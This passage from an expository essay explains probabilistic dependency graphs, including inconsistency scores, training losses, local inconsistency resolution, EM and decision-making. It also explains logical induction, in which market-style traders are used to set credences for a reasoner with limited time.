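OInc(μ) = β₁ × D(μ ‖ p₁) + β₂ × D(μ ‖ p₂) + …

For an arrow with a tail, the term is the relative entropy averaged over the tail's values, using their probabilities under μ. The PDG's inconsistency is the lowest incompatibility of any distribution. If all the weights are positive, the inconsistency is zero exactly when some distribution fits every table.

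In the running example, with both weights set to 1, a distribution that gives A a probability of 0.6 scores 0.0201 nats, all of it from the second claim. One that gives A 0.5 scores 0.0204. The lowest score is about 0.0102, at a probability of 0.5505. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, derives a formula for any two claims p and q about one variable, with weights r and s:

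inconsistency = −(r + s) × log of the sum, over all x, of (p(x)ʳ × q(x)ˢ)^(1/(r + s)).

The two terms are √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5477 for A and √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4472 for not-A. Their sum is 0.9949, and −2 × log 0.9949 is about 0.0102. Dividing 0.5477 by 0.9949 gives the best compromise probability for A, 0.5505. The compromise is thus a weighted geometric mean of the claims, rescaled so that its probabilities add to 1.

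| Claims about the probability of A | Weights | Best compromise | Inconsistency (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5505 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.567 | 0.0135 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.5505 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0.663 | 0.486 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 |

The last row shows the agent with a credence of 0.9 in both A and not-A. Its guaranteed loss to a bookmaker is eight times that of the agent with 0.6 and 0.5, but its inconsistency is about a hundred times as large. For small disagreements, the inconsistency grows with the square of the gap. If one claim with positive weight gives A a probability of 0, the compromise does too. If another claim also gives A a probability of 1, the inconsistency is infinite.

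Giving an arrow a weight of 2 has the same effect as drawing it twice. Doubling every weight doubles the inconsistency without changing the compromise, just as doubling the stakes doubles the loss in a Dutch book. Richardson proves that adding an arrow or raising a weight never lowers the inconsistency, so the measure satisfies Thimm's monotonicity postulate.

Conflicting conditional claims can distort a graph's estimate of how often the condition holds. The study and the modeller's mother disagree by 0.0058 nats about people who use tanning beds, but by only 0.0017 about people who don't. A graph with only these two arrows contains no claim about how many people use tanning beds, so its best-fitting distribution minimizes the disagreement by assuming that nobody does. Richardson describes this kind of adjustment as the model "squirming" to reduce its inconsistency. Adding an arrow for the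 claim that half of all people use tanning beds, with a weight of 1, nearly eliminates the effect and brings the estimate to 49.9%.

### Choosing among distributions that fit

Several distributions may fit the tables equally well. Before the visitor hears that a floomp might be a gun, her two opinions allow the probability that the law bans both to be anything from 0.05 to 0.1. A second score, the structural deficiency, decides between such distributions:

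SDef(μ) = α₁ × H(head₁ | tail₁) + α₂ × H(head₂ | tail₂) + … − H(μ).

H(μ), the entropy of μ, measures the uncertainty about the values of all the variables together. H(head | tail) is the uncertainty about an arrow's head that remains once its tail is known. For the visitor's two opinions, with each α equal to 1, the deficiency is zero when guns and floomps are independent and positive otherwise, so minimizing it gives a joint probability of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

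The modeller minimizes OInc + γ × SDef, where γ sets the importance of structure. Richardson and Halpern prove that if the graph comes from a Bayesian network and each α is 1, the minimum is the network's own distribution for any positive γ and any positive confidence in the tables. When the graph contains conflicts, the result depends on γ. Suppose two sources both give A a probability of 0.7. As γ approaches zero, the result approaches 0.7. With γ, α and β all equal to 1, the result is proportional to the product of the two sources' probabilities, which gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.85.

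Richardson and Halpern regard 0.85 as a mistake, and prefer to let γ approach zero. Whether 0.85 is a mistake depends on the sources. It would be the correct result of combining reports from two witnesses who started from even odds and had separate evidence. But if one agent derived both credences from the same evidence, combining them this way would count that evidence twice. With γ close to zero, a modeller who wants agreement between independent witnesses to count for more has to represent their evidence explicitly.

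### Training losses as inconsistencies

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. Researchers usually choose the loss by convention or trial and error. Richardson showed that many standard losses equal the inconsistency of a PDG that describes the training situation, sometimes up to a constant.

The simplest graph contains a model's distribution p and an arrow that gives probability 1 to the value x that occurred. Its inconsistency is −log p(x), known as the surprisal. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6, the graph's inconsistency is 0.51 if A is true and 0.92 if A is false. The average surprisal over a dataset is the cross-entropy, one of the most common losses for training models that generate text or images. In a PDG, the cross-entropy corresponds to infinite confidence in the data.

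Other losses come from other graphs:

- Squared error results from combining a predictor and the correct labels when both have normally distributed noise.
- A regularizer, which is a penalty for large parameter values, results from adding a prior belief that the parameters are small. The strength of the penalty is the confidence in that prior.
- If a classifier and the true labels are both deterministic, the only distributions that fit both leave out every example the classifier gets wrong. The inconsistency is then −log of the accuracy, times the confidence in the distribution of the examples. For 90% accuracy and a confidence of 1, it is 0.105.

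This can help someone choose a loss in an unusual situation. Richardson considers a predictor that must learn from partly corrupted data and an imperfect simulation. Mixing the two sets of examples treats them as unrelated, so neither can correct errors in the other. Weighting each data point by its probability in the simulation makes the predictor overconfident, in the same way as the 0.85 above. The PDG with both sources gives their weighted geometric mean, which avoids this.

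The results do not show that learning systems work by removing conflict between beliefs. Richardson acknowledges that deriving surprisal from a formula made of information-theoretic quantities is in some ways unsurprising. A modeller can also turn any non-negative loss into an inconsistency by adding an artificial variable that is very likely to be false when the loss is high, then asserting that it is true. Since this works for every such loss, finding a PDG for a loss is weak evidence that the PDG explains it. The graph is more informative when each of its arrows represents something the modeller already believes.

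### What it costs to query the graph

A PDG can be used to answer questions such as how likely cancer is for a smoker who uses tanning beds. Richardson and Halpern's original method was to add a guess at the answer as a new arrow and adjust it until the inconsistency was as low as possible. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) shows that even deciding whether some distribution fits all the tables is NP-hard, like the general test for coherence. Computing the inconsistency, even approximately, is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. This is the only obstacle, however, because a fast way to compute inconsistency would also give a fast way to answer questions.

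The problem is easier for graphs that resemble trees. Treewidth measures this resemblance. It is calculated by sorting the variables into overlapping clusters, so that each arrow lies within some cluster and the clusters form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, in the arrangement that keeps that cluster as small as possible. Richardson and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial for any fixed treewidth. It stores a separate distribution for each cluster, requires the distributions of neighbouring clusters to match on the variables they share, and finds the best set of distributions by convex optimization. The time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables and arrows. If every variable has two values, adding one to the treewidth multiplies the bound on the time by 16.

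On small random graphs, this method was faster and more accurate than general-purpose optimizers. It works only when the weights β are large enough relative to γ × α, or when structure is used only to break ties. For Bayesian networks of fixed treewidth, older methods take time proportional to the number of variables, so using graphs that can represent conflicts currently takes longer, even when there are no conflicts.

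### Repairing a few beliefs at a time

An agent that cannot afford to compute the conflict in its whole belief state may still be able to reduce part of it. Richardson (2023), in *The Local Inconsistency Resolution Algorithm*, proposed a method for this, and Richardson, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, developed and tested it. The agent's beliefs form a PDG whose tables depend on adjustable parameters. The agent then repeats these steps:

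1. Choose what to attend to, by giving each arrow a weight. Arrows with weight zero are ignored.
2. Choose what may change, by giving each parameter a degree of control. At zero the parameter is fixed, and at infinity it can move all the way to its best value.
3. Compute the inconsistency of the part under attention.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that reduces this inconsistency fastest, each in proportion to its degree of control.

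Attending to only part of the graph resembles having fragmented beliefs, and the agent's control over each claim determines which beliefs change. Suppose the agent attends to both claims about A, at 0.6 and 0.5. It moves the 0.5 to 0.6 if it has full control over only the second claim, and the 0.6 to 0.5 if it has full control over only the first. If it has equal control over both, it moves both to about 0.55. All three repairs reduce the inconsistency to zero, so the measure gives no reason to prefer one.

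Richardson, Samiei and colleagues apply the same idea to an image classifier. The graph contains an image, a label and the classifier's table of label probabilities for each image. Its inconsistency is −log of the probability that the classifier gives the label. Training reduces this inconsistency by changing the classifier's parameters, and classification reduces it by changing the label. Changing the image to reduce it produces an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial examples therefore arise from the same process as training and classification, though researchers often treat them as a peculiarity of neural networks.

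### Expectation-maximization as conflict repair

Expectation-maximization, or EM, is a standard method for fitting a model when some relevant facts are hidden. Suppose someone has two coins of unknown bias. In each of two sessions they pick a coin at random and toss it ten times, getting eight heads in the first and three in the second. An observer sees the tosses but not which coin was used, and wants to estimate both biases.

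Let x be the observed tosses in a session, Z the hidden choice of coin, and θ the two biases. The PDG contains x, the model's joint probabilities p(x, Z; θ), and a distribution q(Z) for which coin was in use, with infinite confidence in q. The observation fixes the tosses, and the infinite confidence fixes the distribution of Z, so the inconsistency is

the sum, over z, of q(z) × log(q(z) / p(x, z; θ)).

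Since p(x, z; θ) = p(z | x; θ) × p(x; θ), this is equal to

D(q ‖ p(Z | x; θ)) − log p(x; θ).

Local Inconsistency Resolution now alternates between two choices of what may change:

1. Allow only q to change. The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the probability of each coin given the tosses. This is the expectation step of EM.
2. Allow only θ to change. Because q is now fixed, reducing the inconsistency means increasing the average of log p(x, z; θ) under q. This is the maximization step.

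Suppose the observer first guesses a 0.6 chance of heads for the first coin and 0.5 for the second. The expectation step gives the first coin a 0.733 probability of having been used in the first session and 0.266 in the second. The maximization step then re-estimates each coin's chance of heads by dividing its expected heads by its expected tosses. The new estimate is (0.733 × 8 + 0.266 × 3) / (7.33 + 2.66), or about 0.667, for the first coin and about 0.433 for the second. After the next expectation step, the total inconsistency over the two sessions has fallen from 13.62 to 13.14.

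Neither step of EM can increase the inconsistency, which after each expectation step equals −log of the probability that the model gives the data. This probability therefore never falls from one round to the next. The maximization step doesn't have to find the best θ, since any improvement lowers the inconsistency. As Richardson, Samiei and colleagues note, Neal and Hinton explained EM in a closely related way in 1998.

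Other choices of attention and control reproduce belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring variables, and the computation in a transformer layer, the main component of current language models. To reproduce generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another is trained to detect them, Richardson, Samiei and colleagues have to give some arrows negative attention. Because attention and control can be chosen so freely, the framework makes few predictions until someone specifies how an agent chooses them. The same was true of fragmentation theories that did not specify which fragment an agent uses in which situation.

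### Experiments

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues tested the algorithm on four graphs with four to seven variables and three to six arrows. They filled in the tables at random, which produced initial inconsistencies between 0.145 and 0.210. They ran the algorithm for 20 rounds with different rules for attention. They also measured how far the best-fitting distribution moved, because an agent could remove all conflict by deleting its beliefs or making them uniform.

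| Attention in each round | Average share of inconsistency removed | Average shift in the best-fitting distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All arrows | 99.23% | 0.39 |
| A random half of the arrows | 72.19% | 0.26 |
| All arrows touching one random variable | 99.37% | 0.32 |

Attending to one variable at a time removed as much conflict as attending to the whole graph. But the shifts are large, since a shift of 0.39 means that the probability of some event changed by 39 percentage points. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues attribute part of the shifts' size to the optimizer they used. These graphs are also small enough to solve exactly, so the results don't show how well local repair works on graphs that are too large for that, where agents would need it most.

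A second experiment concerned generative flow networks, which build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The usual training loss compares a whole path's forward probability with its backward probability. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues built a PDG for this and set the attention to each direction by how much more surprising the path was in that direction than in the other. The resulting loss was the usual one divided by the path's length, which stops long paths from dominating.

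Experiments compared the two versions on four artificial tasks, each with 331,776 possible objects. They measured the total difference between the learned and correct probabilities, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). On the hardest task, the new loss reduced the median difference from 1.74 to 1.23, and a similar change to a related loss reduced it from 1.49 to 1.24. On the other three tasks, the medians were nearly the same with and without the change. The gain is modest, and 1.23 is still far from the correct distribution, but the PDG did lead to an improvement to an established method.

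### Decisions, optimism and wishful thinking

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues also use PDGs to model choice. The graph contains the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, a table of how likely each outcome is given the state and the action, and the utility of each outcome. Nothing in this graph makes high utility better than low utility, so they add an artificial variable whose probability of being true grows exponentially with utility, and specify that it is true. Low-utility outcomes then conflict with the rest of the graph, and the agent chooses the action that leaves the least inconsistency.

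Let β_p be the agent's confidence in its beliefs p about the state, and β_b the weight on the artificial variable. Up to a constant, the inconsistency after choosing action a is

−β_p × log of the sum, over states s, of p(s) × exp((β_b / β_p) × EU(s, a)),

where EU(s, a) is the expected utility of a if the state is s. If β_p is infinite and β_b is not, this is lowest for the action with the highest expected utility. If β_b is infinite and β_p is not, only the best case matters, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility in whichever possible state suits it best.

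Between these extremes, the agent is partly optimistic. Consider an agent with coherent credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A, and let utility be money. The most it will pay for a ticket on A depends on the ratio of the two weights:

| β_b / β_p | Highest price for the ticket on A |
| --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, the agent will also pay up to 0.52 for a ticket on not-A. If it values each ticket separately, a bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for a total of 1.23, although together they always pay exactly 1. So an agent with coherent credences can be open to a Dutch book because of how it makes decisions. The rule also depends on the units of utility. Rescaling every utility by a factor of ten has the same effect as multiplying β_b by ten, whereas in standard decision theory it does not change any decision.

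The same method determines how much the agent with conflicting claims of 0.6 and 0.5 will pay for the ticket on A. If β_b is very small relative to the weights on the two claims, the agent pays up to 0.55, the best compromise. With all three weights equal to 1, it pays up to 0.61, more than either claim alone would justify.

The distribution that minimizes the conflict is optimistic because it shifts towards states in which the agent does well. For example, if an agent with credence 0.6 in A holds a ticket on A and the weights are equal, the best-fitting distribution gives A a probability of 0.80. Infinite confidence in p prevents this shift.

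Richardson, Samiei and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can reduce the conflict between what it wants and what it expects. It can change its action, which is ordinary decision-making. It can change its preferences and become content with its situation. Or it can change its beliefs, which is wishful thinking and is what Carlos does about his driving test.

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues object that wishful thinking may cause more conflict later. For example, if the evidence supports 0.6, the ticket holder who adopts a credence of 0.80 in A raises their expected surprisal on learning the truth from 0.67 to 0.78. Local Inconsistency Resolution cannot take this into account because it reduces only present inconsistency. If the parameters it may change include the agent's beliefs about the world, it will change those beliefs to suit the agent's wishes. The modeller has to prevent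 this by putting those beliefs outside the algorithm's control, while still letting evidence change them.

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues suggest that systems built on this principle could be safer, because they would act by resolving conflicts among explicit beliefs rather than by rigidly pursuing a fixed goal. Their own decision result gives reason to doubt this, since a system with infinite confidence in its beliefs and control only over its actions is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, while one with less confidence may deceive itself. Explicit beliefs would still make such a system easier to inspect.

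### What local repair misses

An agent that attends to only a few credences at a time can miss some conflicts. The three credences of 0.7 about how Ann, Bob and Cleo voted have an inconsistency of about 0.008, and the best compromise is 2/3 for each. But an agent that attends to only two of them at a time will find an inconsistency of zero and never change them.

Reducing the inconsistency among the claims an agent attends to can also increase its overall inconsistency. Suppose that two further claims also give A a probability of 0.6, but the agent attends only to the original 0.6 and 0.5. It may change only the 0.6, so it lowers that to 0.5. The inconsistency between the two claims it attends to drops from 0.010 to zero, but the inconsistency of all four rises from 0.015 to 0.020. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues leave open under what conditions the algorithm converges, and how an agent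 could learn to choose well what to attend to.

### Where the weights come from

The weights influence the result as much as the probabilities do. In the running example, a modeller can obtain any value between 0.5 and 0.6 by changing the ratio of the two weights.

In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) explains that these weights measure trust in a piece of information, which is different from its probability. If an unreliable source reports something the agent already believes, the agent can have little confidence in the report and still think it is probably true. Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Someone who wants a hiring system to discriminate less than past managers did should give little weight to records of past hiring decisions, even if those records are accurate.

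The right weight can sometimes be calculated. A Kalman filter, which tracks a quantity such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements, moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. The best fraction is σ² / (σ² + r²), where σ² is the variance of the current estimate and r² is the variance of the sensor's noise. If the variances are 4 and 1, the filter moves 80% of the way. But the formula requires a known noise level and errors that are independent of the quantity, and an agent rarely has comparable information about its own opinions.

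Even the scale for measuring confidence is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an agent with credence 0.6 in A learns A with confidence 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (accept it fully). One natural rule averages the old credence with certainty, giving 0.8. A rule from Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence gives 0.75. Richardson proves that confidence on such a scale can always be converted into an additive weight, but only up to a choice of units.

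The choice of weights matters a great deal in Konek's example of Joshua, a bettor with a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. If the two credences have equal weight, the best compromise for heads is 0.5, which again leads him to the worse option. He chooses correctly if the compromise is below 1/3, but that requires him to trust his credence in heads more than three times as much as his credence in tails. He has grounds for doing so because he knows the chance of heads, but this knowledge can affect the result only if it is added to the graph as a weight or another arrow.

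## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit forever

Drawing a probabilistic dependency graph requires knowing which claims are connected, and a reasoner with limited time often doesn't know this. It may have a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.5 in another without noticing that the second is equivalent to the negation of the first. In such cases of logical uncertainty, the reasoner has all the information needed to settle the matter but hasn't worked out what follows from it. Thought alone can and should change its credence about a digit of pi, whereas it would need new evidence to learn how a hidden coin landed.

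*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such credences. The credences may be incoherent on any particular day, but no efficient betting strategy may keep making money from them forever.

### Earlier theories of limited reasoners

The problem is much older. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, I. J. Good recognized in 1950 that only a logically omniscient agent can have coherent credences. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined credences in the sentences of a formal language as coherent if every theorem has credence 1, every sentence that the axioms refute has credence 0, and the credences in two sentences that provably exclude each other add up to the credence that one or the other is true. An agent with unlimited time could aim for this, but the definition doesn't specify what the agent should believe in the meantime.

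Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the demands of coherence should apply only to what the agent has already proved. Ordinarily, if A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. On Hacking's proposal, the agent has to respect this only once it knows that A implies B. That makes the theory usable, but it leaves out how mathematicians weigh evidence for claims they haven't proved. They have a good deal of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, and some of them are surely right to be more confident in it than others.

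Hacking also considered weakening the Dutch book condition. Ellery Eells explained in 1990 that it needs weakening because a bookmaker can make a sure profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Logical induction is a precise version of this weakening.

### A market in sentences

The theory has three components:

- Prices. On each day n, the agent sets a price Pₙ(A) from 0 to 1 for every sentence A, which is its credence in A, and will buy or sell tickets on A at that price.
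- A theorem prover. By day n it has output a finite set of sentences, and it never withdraws any. In the standard example, these are all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders. A trader is a program that runs for a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n³ steps on day n. In that time it writes a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into a list of purchases and sales. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices has only a small effect on the trades.

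Many tickets will not pay out for a long time, if ever, because the theorem prover is slow and some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and labels as true every sentence the theorem prover has output so far. A plausible world may still be impossible for reasons the theorem prover hasn't found yet.

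Let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. Each ticket on A that the trader bought on day i adds W(A) − Pᵢ(A) to the value of its holdings in W, and each ticket it sold that day adds Pᵢ(A) − W(A). The trader's plausible values are the values of its holdings on each day n in each world plausible on that day.

A trader exploits the prices if its plausible values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

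Suppose the agent from the running example keeps its prices at 0.60 for A and 0.50 for not-A. Each day, a trader sells it one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.10. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two tickets pays 1, so the trader gains 0.10 a day. Its total gain by day n is 0.10n, which never falls below zero and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the agent. If the agent corrects its prices for good after 100 days, the trader's gains stop at 10, which the criterion permits. But gradually lowering the sum of the prices towards 1 may not be enough. If the two prices add up to 1 + 1/n² on day n, a trader who sells n² tickets of each kind that day still gains 1 a day.

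### How this differs from the Dutch book condition

The criterion is weaker than the Dutch book condition in two ways. Garrabrant and colleagues mention both in an early draft, which requires that no efficient algorithm's Dutch book can exploit the beliefs "indefinitely". First, only efficient traders count. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in each of a long series of claims that some remote digit of pi is a 7. A bookmaker who could compute the digits would have a sure profit on every claim, but an efficient trader would not, assuming the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Second, a finite loss, however large, doesn't count as exploitation.

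In another respect the criterion is stricter, because the trader's gain doesn't have to be certain. A coherent agent can permanently price a claim A at 0 and not-A at 1 even though A could be true, and no Dutch book against it exists. But if the theorem prover never refutes A, a trader can take a free ticket on A every day. The trader risks nothing, and the value of its holdings grows without limit in the worlds where A is true, so the agent fails the criterion.

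### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every theorem prover by giving an algorithm that computes one. On each day n, the algorithm works out what the traders would do and chooses prices at which they can't profit:

1. List the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
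2. Cap their budgets. For the kth trader on the list and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b in any plausible world.
3. Combine them. Each copy gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), and trader k joins the market on day k. The largest possible losses of all the copies, multiplied by their weights, add up to only 2. If one copy gained without limit, the others could not cancel its gains, so the combined trader would gain without limit too.
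4. Choose prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n in any world. Its gains over all days then add up to less than 1.

The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and it follows from step 3 that no efficient trader does.

A fixed-point argument shows that the prices in step 4 exist. The argument uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either doesn't trade, buys tickets for 1, or sells them for 0, and none of these can make money.

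Suppose the only trader sells tickets on both A and not-A when their prices add up to more than 1, and buys both when they add up to less, in proportion to the difference. At 0.60 and 0.50 it would sell 0.1 tickets of each, so the adjustment lowers the prices to 0.50 and 0.40. These add up to only 0.90, so the trader would buy 0.1 of each, and the next adjustment restores 0.60 and 0.50. With repeated adjustments, the prices would alternate between these two pairs forever. The algorithm instead searches through all possible lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point. In this example every coherent pair is a fixed point, including (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45). The agent's final pair depends on the order of the search and on what any other traders do.

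The traders' formulas have to be continuous because some sentences refer to their own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price today is below 0.50. If a trader could buy this sentence at any price below 0.50 and sell it at 0.50 or above, no price would stop the trading. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

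### Prices settle, and become coherent in the limit

The price of every sentence converges, and the proof is a typical use of the criterion. Suppose the price of a sentence A never settled. Then it would drop below some number, say 0.50, and rise above some higher number, say 0.60, infinitely often. A trader could buy a ticket each time the price dropped below 0.50 and sell it when the price rose above 0.60. It would never risk more than 0.50 and would gain at least 0.10 per round, so its profit would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out.

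In the full proof, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the trader continuous by having it buy part of a ticket when the price is only moderately low, and similarly when it sells. They also never let it hold more than one ticket. Otherwise it might buy 10 tickets before it could sell, then 100 in the next round and then 1,000, and its possible losses would be unlimited.

Similar arguments prove that the limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. For example, if the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 0.10 a day by buying tickets.

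The Dutch book condition applies to beliefs at a single moment, so it allows an agent to switch forever between the coherent pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). A logical inductor cannot do this, because its beliefs must converge.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

It is easy to get the right credences in theorems eventually. An agent could start with credence 0 in every sentence and change its credence in a sentence to 1 when a theorem prover outputs it. The more interesting results concern the agent's credences in theorems before they are proved.

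Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof of this, and the program takes longer to run on larger inputs. For each n, consider the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The sentence is quick to write down, but running the program may be the only way to prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, no matter how long the proof takes. If the price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy a ticket each time, wait for the proof, collect the payout and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

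The agent also learns how sentences are related before it knows which are true. Its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about 1 before it has any idea which output to expect. The same applies to every linear constraint on truth values that a program can write down efficiently. For example, a trader can sell tickets at 0.70 each on all three claims about how Ann, Bob and Cleo voted, and gain at least 0.10 without knowing how anyone voted. Some trader on the list already looks at three claims at a time, so a logical inductor needs no separate step to do so.

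If no efficient method can predict which sentences in a series are true, their prices approach the overall fraction that are true. For example, if sufficiently remote digits of pi are unpredictable in this way, the price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 over a series of them. This price matches the sensible person's credence of 0.1 in the first section, which a strict reading of the probability axioms rules out. Each price later goes to 0 or 1, when the theorem prover settles the sentence.

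If the agent prices infinitely many sentences at about 0.8, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8, so the agent is well calibrated. But the proportion doesn't always converge. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of pi. At the start of a block, 0.5 is the right price for each of its sentences. But after a long block of true sentences the agent will seem to have been badly underconfident, and after a long block of false ones it will seem overconfident. In such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee good calibration only at infinitely many moments, or on sentences far enough apart that the agent learns whether each one is true before pricing the next.

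### Credences about its own credences

Peano arithmetic can describe programs, including the one that sets the agent's prices, so the agent also has credences about its own credences. When its price for a sentence lies in a given range, the agent learns to be nearly certain that it does, unless the price is very close to an edge of the range.

Sentences about a logical inductor's own prices don't lead to paradox. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.80. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.80 as n grows. Traders would buy if it stayed clearly below 0.80, because the sentences would all be true, and sell if it stayed clearly above, because they would all be false. The price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side it will fall on.

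The agent also learns to trust its future credences. Its price for a sentence today comes close to its estimate of the later price, since a trader could profit from any predictable change. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) emphasize that this self-trust and the ability to outpace the theorem prover both follow from the single criterion. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important, much as the Dutch book theorem supports the probability axioms by deriving them all from one condition.

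### General claims that stay uncertain

Gaifman also required a reasoner to become certain of a true general claim as it checked more and more of the claim's instances, and logical inductors don't meet this requirement. One such claim is that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor learns to expect no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a program can compute, however large. But its credence in the general claim stays below 1 forever, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the price approached 1, a trader could sell one ticket when the price passed 1/2, another when it passed 3/4, another at 7/8, and so on. The trader would risk at most 1 in total, but its gains would be unlimited in the worlds where the claim is false, and the theorem prover never rules those worlds out.

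Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can become coherent in the limit and also satisfy Gaifman's requirement for general claims of every complexity. Such a method would have to converge to credence 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic, which no computable sequence of credences can do. The caution is therefore a reasonable compromise. It also lets the agent later adopt any new axiom that is consistent with the old ones and still be a logical inductor, because the agent never rules out anything its axioms leave open.

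### Incoherent every day, with no deadline for improvement

A logical inductor for arithmetic is incoherent on every day. On any day, the algorithm gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences. Every other sentence has a price of 0, and in most cases so does its negation.

A better algorithm could not avoid incoherence altogether. Suppose a program computed an exact price for every sentence, and the prices were coherent with Peano arithmetic. Someone could then go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the price of the conjunction of all accepted sentences positive. Coherence guarantees that at least one of the two choices would work. The accepted sentences would form a computable, consistent set that settled every question of arithmetic, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

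The daily errors can also be large. An agent that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two sentences might price "B and C" at 0.12 and C at 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second, the usual way to calculate the probability of B given C, would then give 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days never affects whether a sequence is a logical inductor. An agent could set every price to 0 on day 23, or give nonsensical answers for the first billion days, and still satisfy the criterion. So you can't tell from a finite record of someone's credences whether they satisfy it.

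No program can compute, in general, how long the agent needs to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a rule could compute, for every theorem and every threshold such as 0.99, a day after which the theorem's price stayed above that threshold. A program could then decide whether any given sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a threshold that the price fails to exceed on some day after the computed one. The first search would succeed if the sentence was a theorem, and the second would succeed if it wasn't, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no such rule exists.

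The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches through possible price lists one by one, and for a list of m sentences it may have to check up to 2ᵐ ways to make them true or false. The same exponential growth makes the general test for coherence impractical. Limiting traders to, say, n² steps would allow faster algorithms, but these would learn fewer patterns.

### Cases where the criterion is too weak or too strict

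Whether prices satisfy the criterion depends on the theorem prover, and with some theorem provers it is trivial to satisfy. Suppose the language has only one basic sentence, A, and the theorem prover outputs A on the first day. Only one world is then plausible, and an agent whose prices always match that world is a logical inductor even though it has learned nothing. More generally, someone who knows in advance what a theorem prover will output can build some of that knowledge into the prices.

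The most extreme case is a theorem prover that contradicts itself. Suppose we replace the theorem prover with the bridge database from the section on paraconsistent logic, which outputs both p and not-p. From then on, no world is plausible, so there are no further values to count, and every trader's plausible values have an upper bound. No trader exploits any prices, so every sequence of prices is a logical inductor, which is another form of explosion. Logical induction can deal with conflicts in an agent's credences, but not in its settled information. An agent with conflicting information would have to treat the reports about the bridge as sentences to price, not as facts.

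A natural fix for the first problem is to apply the criterion to a method instead of a single sequence of prices. The method would have to produce a logical inductor for any theorem prover, so no one could build in the answers. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues meets this stronger standard. The standard doesn't help with contradictory information, because any prices would still be acceptable.

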